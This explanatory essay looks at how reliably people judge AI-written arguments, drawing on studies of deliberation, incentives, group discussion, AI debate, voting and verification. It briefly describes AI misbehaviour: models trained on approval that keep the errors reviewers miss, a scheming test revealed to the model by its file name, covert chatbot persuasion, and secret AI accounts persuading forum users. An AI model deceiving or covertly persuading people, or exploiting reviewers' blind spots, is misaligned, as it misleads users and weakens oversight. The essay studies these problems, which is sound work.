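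When participants had time to think, they accepted fewer false headlines but about as many true ones, so they were better at telling the two apart. The published coefficients imply that the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. Participants also became slightly more sceptical overall, but scepticism alone would have made them reject more true headlines too.

Extra time helped participants tell true headlines from false ones. They accepted more headlines that suited their party, but by about the same amount whether or not they were in a hurry. Some psychologists had expected extra time to make people more partisan, because they would use it to defend their own side.

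With headlines that were neutral or went against their politics, a hurried first answer also left people worse at telling true from false on their second attempt than people who had answered only once.

A headline contains no reasoning, so participants could use the time only to recall what they knew and consider whether the event was likely. Seven seconds is also very short. The experiment is therefore better evidence that extreme haste harms judgment than that spending ten minutes on an argument is better than spending five. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, longer reflection didn't make academics any less sensitive to the order and wording of moral dilemmas.

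### Paying people to get it right

In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 students in Nairobi a bonus for solving well-known reasoning problems. Some could earn 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30), a normal payment for such experiments, while others could earn 13,000, more than the typical participant's monthly income.

One problem was a version of the Wason selection task, the card puzzle that people solved no better after a 40-hour logic course. The rule was that every even-numbered card is green on the back, and the cards showed 3, 8, green and brown. To test the rule, one has to turn over the 8 and the brown card, because only an even number paired with brown would break it.

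In another problem, 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but participants tended to give much higher figures.

Enke and colleagues also used easier versions, which gave the medical figures as numbers of people or replaced the card rule with a legal drinking age. The table shows how the larger bonus changed the share of correct answers.

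| Problem | Correct with small bonus | Change with large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Problems like the medical test, in percentages | 11% | −2.7 points |
| The same, in numbers of people | 25% | +7.5 points |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Cards about the drinking age | 59% | +2.8 points |

Participants took about 40% longer when the large bonus was at stake, so they were evidently trying harder. Only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The results rule out gains of more than 4 points on the two abstract problems but allow for gains of up to 14 or 18 points on the easier versions. Experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted that the large bonus would raise performance by about a quarter.

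Money may have helped with the trick questions because their tempting answers are easy to disprove. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 shillings, but then the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120. But someone who doesn't see why the brown card matters gains little by looking at it for longer. Across the problems, an extra minute of work was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of being right. Participants were also fairly confident in their answers, and the size of the bonus hardly affected their confidence.

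The same distinction probably applies to AI-written arguments. Extra effort could help a reader notice that DeepSeek's point about Luther's theses was irrelevant, but not that Claude had invented its monastery records. Liu and colleagues offered quiz takers a £10 bonus for being among the most accurate, and Claude still misled many of them.

### Why groups can solve what individuals can't

Discussion does far more than money to improve performance on the card problem. In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% of people solved it in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% of people working alone, according to *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014). Later experiments found smaller but still large improvements, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

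Groups do well here because the answer can be shown to be correct. Once one member explains why the brown card matters, the others can see it for themselves, whatever they think of the speaker, so a single member who understands the problem can convince the whole group. Psychologists call this pattern "truth wins".

Trouche and colleagues tested whether the group member who is right persuades the others only by sounding confident. They had 42 students in Paris answer three trick questions and then read a short printed argument from an earlier participant, with no indication of how confident that person had been. Students with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one on 40 occasions and switched on 18 of them. Students with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one on 35 occasions and never switched.

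Students who had already solved a problem would resist a wrong answer to it, so that comparison doesn't prove they were weighing the arguments. A follow-up with a different puzzle is more informative. In the puzzle, Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her.

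Of 50 people who gave the usual wrong answer, "it can't be determined", 21 changed their minds after reading arguments for both answers. Other participants read the same arguments but were asked whether a married person is looking at another married person. For that question, "it can't be determined" is correct and the argument for "yes" is invalid. Only 1 of the 26 people who had answered correctly accepted the invalid argument.

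The two groups started from the same answer and read the same words, so the difference must come from how well the argument fitted the question. Treating a change of mind as acceptance gives a high d′ of about 1.6, but the flaw was easy to notice because the invalid argument answered a different question from the one the readers were asked.

Trouche and colleagues then had students work on the original puzzle alone and in groups of three to five. 22% solved it alone, and 63% did after discussion. In all 11 groups where someone had solved it beforehand, that person's answer prevailed, even though the most confident member had been wrong in four. The researchers left out one group that rejected the answer because, reasonably, a widower might count as neither married nor unmarried. Afterwards, 39% of the students solved two similar puzzles on their own, so some had learned the reasoning and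 not just the answer.

### When nobody can demonstrate the answer

For a group to reach the right answer through discussion, at least one member has to know how to demonstrate it, and the others have to be able to follow the demonstration. A historian in the group may know that a claim in an AI's argument is false, but if nobody can look it up, the others have to decide whether to believe the historian or the AI.

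Members' confidence can influence the answer a group settles on. Trouche and colleagues cite research by Koriat on general knowledge questions, in which weighting each member's answer by their confidence was enough to reproduce the group's answer. Confidence can matter even in mathematics. In an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek, the more confident member of a pair was wrong about an easy problem in 12 cases, and the pair adopted the wrong answer in 7 of them. A member who has just read a persuasive AI argument for a wrong answer may well be the more confident one.

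A group discussing a moral or philosophical argument can demonstrate some flaws but not others. One member can show the rest that the argument changes the meaning of "exploit" halfway through, but nobody can show in the same way that diverting a trolley is as bad as pushing a man in front of it.

Discussion also needs disagreement to help. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, it improves performance when group members share incentives but disagree about something. This fits the theory that people examine other people's arguments more carefully than their own. *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (Mercier and Landemore, 2012) uses that theory to explain why groups sometimes decide better than individuals and sometimes worse. If everyone in a group already likes an argument's conclusion, nobody has much reason to look for flaws in it.

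### People judging AI debates

Carro and colleagues tested group discussion on questions that participants couldn't settle by reasoning alone. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten topics in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair for three rounds.

One true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false alternative was that it had supported research and then decided such flights weren't viable. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, while its opponent denied that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner. Participants were told not to look anything up.

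The researchers collected 507 judgments from people, but each condition had far fewer. The table shows how often participants were right.

| Condition | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before group discussion | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |

In the ordinary debate condition, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse, a statistically significant improvement. In consultancy, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Average confidence nevertheless rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73 out of 100) than in debate (from 58 to 68).

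A rough calculation puts the improvement from debate at between 7 and 26 points. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had plenty of room to improve. With so few people, the 57.6% it reached isn't clearly better than guessing, and its 9-point lead over the consultancy group could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions. For example, someone who had read the debate about policy in the 1970s might be asked whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or test flight. Participants were right about such questions 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correcting for multiple tests). They were right about 57.6% of the questions that had been debated, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 15 points in one direction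 to 13 in the other, so accuracy could be much lower on related questions than on debated ones.

After reading a debate and answering on their own, participants talked online in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, so accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Discussion probably didn't help because nobody could show the others which answer was right. For example, a participant who remembered Concorde could mention it, but the debate already had.

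In another condition, each participant deliberated with two AI judges instructed to defend opposite answers. Accuracy rose by about 3 points during the deliberation, but this increase was not significant either.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

Judges can also answer separately and go with the majority. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

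0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. But if the wrong answer is more tempting, so that each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more judges lowers that figure further. Wen and colleagues' judges were in roughly this position after the question-answering model was trained for task-specific approval, so a vote among them would probably have lowered their accuracy further.

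The gain from voting also depends on how independent the judges are. If three judges who are each right 60% of the time always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 60% of the time. If they share a single impression half the time and judge independently otherwise, the majority is right 62.4% of the time. People who read the same AI-written argument are likely to overlook the same flaws.

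Carro and colleagues simulated majority votes by sorting individual answers into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave confident answers more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest result for any method they tried with people. But after the debate, weighted voting was right in only two more of the 72 groups than simple majority voting.

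Weighting may have helped because people's confidence after a debate was somewhat informative. They were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more, compared with 61% overall. But they were that confident in only about 28% of their answers.

Accuracy varied much more with what the members had believed beforehand. Before reading anything, participants had answered a general question about the topic, such as whether anyone had ever developed supersonic aircraft. After the debate, weighted voting was right 86% of the time in groups where most members had answered that question correctly. In the other groups, the debate raised accuracy from 19% to 44%, which was still worse than chance.

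Carro and colleagues also studied panels of AI judges, where they could control who was in the minority. They instructed each judge to start from either the right or the wrong general belief about the topic. The judges then read a debate, answered, and deliberated in panels of three or seven. Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, while others mixed several models. The table shows how often judges whose answer was in the minority changed it during deliberation.

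| Panel | Minority judges given the right belief | Minority judges given the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges in the minority switched to the majority's view more often when they were right than when they were wrong, though the difference was not statistically significant. In panels of different models, they switched more often when they were wrong, but mixing models had a clear effect only in panels of seven. The judges in mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the mix of models may not have caused the change.

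Requiring panels to agree did more harm. When three identical models had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during the deliberation. These models were following instructions about what to believe, so people might behave differently. Anyone who convenes a panel to check an AI's argument can still guard against the problem easily by recording each member's answer before the discussion begins.

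## How far can human judgment of AI arguments be relied on?

Someone who asks an AI for an argument, reads it and finds it convincing will usually take their own approval as a sign that the argument is sound. There is a simple case for thinking that it is a poor sign:

1. Readers accept many unsound arguments.
2. AI can produce convincing unsound arguments in quantity.
3. In philosophy and other conceptual work, no later test exposes the error.
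4. Therefore, a reader's approval of an AI-written argument in these fields is weak evidence that it is sound.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One leading plan is to have AI do more of this research, including judging whether the next system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues think that people could approve a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

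### What a reader's approval is worth

The experiments leave little doubt that readers accept many unsound arguments. That alone doesn't make their approval worthless, because they may accept sound arguments far more often. What an approval is worth depends on the reader's hit rate, their false-alarm rate, and how common sound arguments are to begin with:

share of accepted arguments that are sound = (hit rate × share sound) / (hit rate × share sound + false-alarm rate × share unsound)

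Of the two imaginary readers from the start, Reader A accepts 80% of sound arguments and 70% of unsound ones, while Reader B accepts 50% and 10%.

| Share of all arguments that are sound | Share sound among those A accepts | Share sound among those B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 83% |
| 10% | 11% | 36% |

In either case, A's approval is almost no evidence that an argument is sound. B's approval is much stronger evidence, because it multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by five. But when only one argument in ten is sound, most of the arguments B accepts are still unsound.

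In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, people who judged language models' explanations of exam answers did about as well as reader A. People who had been told to look for errors in short news comments probably did better, but few people look for errors when they read a chatbot's answer. Nobody knows what share of AI-written philosophical arguments is sound, so we can't tell which row of the table applies.

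B's false-alarm rate also depends on which unsound arguments B meets. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when an AI is trained on human approval, the mistakes it still makes tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If such training raised B's false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, the figures in B's column would fall to 63% and 16%.

They also expect AI to make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. An AI might name a test for hidden motives "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model taking it. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may never check the file names.

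### When the AI can try again

AI's ability to write convincing arguments isn't in much doubt. It defended false answers and conspiracy theories successfully in earlier experiments, and it out-persuaded elite debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, also found it nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. (Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, points out that the donations were fractions of a pound.)

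Quantity is a problem even if the arguments get no more convincing. Suppose B reads ten unsound arguments and has an independent 10% chance of accepting each. The chance that B accepts at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

For A, it is over 99.9%. The same process can happen without anyone intending it, when a user who isn't persuaded by an AI's first argument keeps asking for another until one persuades them.

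This kind of selection also makes approval less informative. Suppose an AI writes ten sound arguments if a conclusion is true and ten unsound ones if it is false, and the two cases are equally likely. B would be convinced by at least one argument 99.9% of the time in the first case and 65% of the time in the second. Being convinced by at least one of the ten should raise B's confidence in the conclusion only from 50% to 61%, whereas being convinced by a single argument chosen in advance would raise it to 83%.

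B could do much better by also counting the arguments that weren't convincing. B would find at least three of the ten convincing 95% of the time if the conclusion were true, but only 7% of the time if it were false. If B believed the conclusion only when this happened, that belief would be right 93% of the time. Users can't do this if they stop at the first convincing argument or see only the AI's best attempt.

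All of this assumes that B's errors are independent. If the ten arguments are rewordings of one argument with one flaw, B may miss the flaw in all of them or in none. Asking again then adds less risk, but ten acceptances provide little more evidence than one.

### Fields where nothing settles the matter

Many fields survive bad judgment because someone eventually finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium once thought to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, but later experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led the field to abandon it.

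In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In normal science, they have to interpret experiments and decide which hypotheses fit, but new data can prove them wrong. He includes mathematics in this category because it has strong methods of checking. Conceptual research lacks these checks, so people can only think about the work and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future, and some political debates.

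Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean research that can't be checked with mathematics or observations at the time someone has to decide whether to trust it. A forecast counts, even though events will eventually show whether it was right. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could check it.

Carlsmith considers people's record at evaluating philosophical work fairly weak, since they have disagreed about the same questions for so long. But he doesn't think evaluation is hopeless, because philosophers often agree about whether a paper is good or an objection is forceful, even when they disagree about the conclusion. He also thinks researchers could use AI to develop better methods of evaluation in fields with known answers. For example, they could train a model without some recent results in string theory, then see whether physicists from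 other specialties could use the model to reproduce them. If a method works there, it might also help in philosophy. That transfer is the doubtful step, and Carlsmith accepts that such experiments are harder to run where people agree less about the right result.

Later tests do sometimes expose errors in philosophy, so the premise that they never do is too strong. Many philosophers once thought that knowledge was justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described two short cases in which someone has a justified true belief but doesn't seem to have knowledge, and most philosophers abandoned the definition. But that correction took a clever counterexample and widespread agreement about the cases, and no one can predict when either will come. A better version of the premise is that no test is likely to expose the error before someone relies on the argument. For example, a hospital ethics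 committee that has to set a policy this month can't wait for someone to find a counterexample.

### What a proof checker can and cannot do

Mathematics has a much faster remedy, which is to have a computer check the proof. In 2026, AI systems settled many questions that had been open for years, and computers checked several of the most important proofs. A program such as Lean confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, however persuasive the proof is to a reader. Because the checker almost never accepts a bad proof, it will reject ten thousand of them as reliably as it rejects one. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

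Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, two philosophers who now work in the software industry, are trying to bring some of this to philosophy. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes their prototype, Pensatura, which uses AI to research a question, develop arguments and examine objections. For every argument, it records the premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, and an objection can target that claim separately. It uses Lean to check the arguments it has put into formal language. So far it covers philosophical questions about AI research.

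A system like this could catch a conclusion that doesn't follow. But Lean can't check whether a moral premise is true, and it can miss a fallacy that disappears in translation. Suppose someone argues that unpaid internships "exploit" people in the sense of making use of them, then treats "exploit" as meaning unfair treatment. If the translator uses one symbol for both meanings, Lean will accept the argument as valid. It will reject the argument only if the translator notices the change of meaning and uses two symbols.

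The volume of AI-written text is also a difficulty. Clay reports that Pensatura already processes about two billion tokens (fragments of text) a day, or roughly 1.5 billion words. If only one word in a thousand ended up in a finished argument, about 13 people would have to read full-time just to keep up, without checking anything.

### Does it matter who wrote the argument?

A reader who can't tell whether a premise is true may look for evidence outside the argument. Eric Schwitzgebel, whose case for human authorship Daily Nous quotes, points out that readers have limited time and expertise, so they need some way to decide which details to check and how far to trust the rest.

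Schwitzgebel is putting human experts and AI in different rows of the table above. If half of the experts' arguments were sound and only one in ten of the AI's, an argument B approved would have an 83% chance of being sound if it came from an expert and 36% if it came from the AI. This difference depends entirely on experts being better than AI. Schwitzgebel believes they are, but one reader said this is open to challenge, and it could stop being true as models improve.

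Schwitzgebel's other reason bears more directly on human approval. An expert who writes a sentence has to choose every word, while one who reads an AI's sentence can accept a word that is only approximately right. If so, a philosopher who checks and signs an AI-written paper has scrutinized it less than if they had written it, and their approval is worth less than their authorship would be. He offers this as an observation, not an experimental result, though it fits the evidence that people rarely notice flaws in prose they weren't told to inspect.

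Other philosophers replied that authorship is hard to use in judging papers. Eli Alshanetsky pointed out that journals have no public way to verify it, so they would rely on authors' pledges and editors' hunches. Dale Miller suggested that once a paper has passed review at a leading journal, it matters much less who wrote it. That is right if the referees are good at catching AI's mistakes, but it is unclear whether they are.

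### Is persuasion in the laboratory a guide to ordinary life?

Several writers think the experiments make AI look more dangerous than it is. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

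Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy. Since chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

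Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections and found almost none. In one campaign that used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those kept talking for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every thousand voters texted. He also notes that Republicans did about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls had predicted. The election result is weak evidence because so much else affects elections, but the texting figures suggest a plausible explanation, which is that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, as Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

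One experiment outside the laboratory did find a large effect. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on an online forum where users invite others to change their views. The accounts were more successful than about 98% of the forum's human users. People go to that forum to read opposing arguments, so the AI already had their attention there too.

This is reassuring about propaganda, but much less so about people who check AI reasoning. A referee reading an AI-written paper, or a patient asking a chatbot to explain a diagnosis, has already chosen to pay attention, like the laboratory participants and unlike the voters who ignored the text messages. A small effect also doesn't show good judgment, since people who never read an AI's arguments can't be misled by the unsound ones or learn from the sound ones.

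### Combining imperfect checks

A reader who is only modestly good at telling sound arguments from unsound ones can still be useful as one check among several. Suppose one argument in ten is sound. If one reader like B accepts an argument, the chance that it is sound is 36%. If a second such reader also accepts it, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 74%. With three such readers, it is 93%. If the second reader makes exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 36%.

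About 12 readers like A would all have to accept an argument independently to provide as much evidence that it is sound as B's acceptance alone. Such a group would unanimously accept only 7% of sound arguments.

Correlated errors are a central worry for Bowkis and colleagues. AI systems with the same training can make the same mistakes, and human researchers also share biases. Bowkis and colleagues warn that someone who treats related pieces of evidence as independent could get a safety assessment badly wrong, even if every study behind it were correct.

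In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues worked out when a person could safely accept one model's answer by making a series of small checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI replies. The reader rejects the claim as soon as a check fails. Each pass multiplies an evidence score, which starts at 1, by 1/q, where:

q = 1 − (chance that the reader does the check correctly) × (chance that a correct check exposes a false claim)

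If the reader accepts only when the score reaches 20, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most 1 in 20.

The main example is a conference timetable that an AI claims has no clashes. The organiser picks a requirement at random, such as that one speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks it against the records. If only one of 100 requirements is broken, a correct check has a 1% chance of finding it. Even if the organiser does 90% of the checks correctly, each passed check raises the score by less than 1%, and the organiser would need more than 300 of them to accept the timetable.

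Other claims are easier to check, such as the answer to a large matrix multiplication. A quick random test exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. With the error rates that Zhang and colleagues assume, five such tests would miss a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time, while redoing the whole multiplication by hand could miss one up to 6.2% of the time, because a tired person might slip. But each extra check is also another chance for a slip to make the reviewer reject a true claim, so a longer review isn't always better.

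They haven't tested this with people, but they did report simulations in which one AI questioned another, without following the strict rule. The judge's performance depended heavily on the difficulty of the subject. Claude Haiku 4.5 was fairly good at judging a stronger model's answers to graduate-level science questions. It accepted 67% of the right answers and 15% of the wrong ones (a d′ of about 1.5), not counting answers the stronger model changed along the way. On a much harder exam, its judgments were useless, as it accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

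People might also ask too few questions, since Tomaino found that they argue less with AI than with other people. A method that relies on readers challenging the AI won't do much for those who see no point in challenging it.

Zhang and colleagues exclude contested judgments from their guarantees. A reader could still randomly check some parts of a philosophical essay, such as its citations. If an AI-written essay on abortion had 40 citations and misreported four of them, checking ten at random would expose at least one error 70% of the time. But the essay's conclusion may depend on whether a fetus has a right to life, and a reader can't test that premise this way because there is no list of items to sample.
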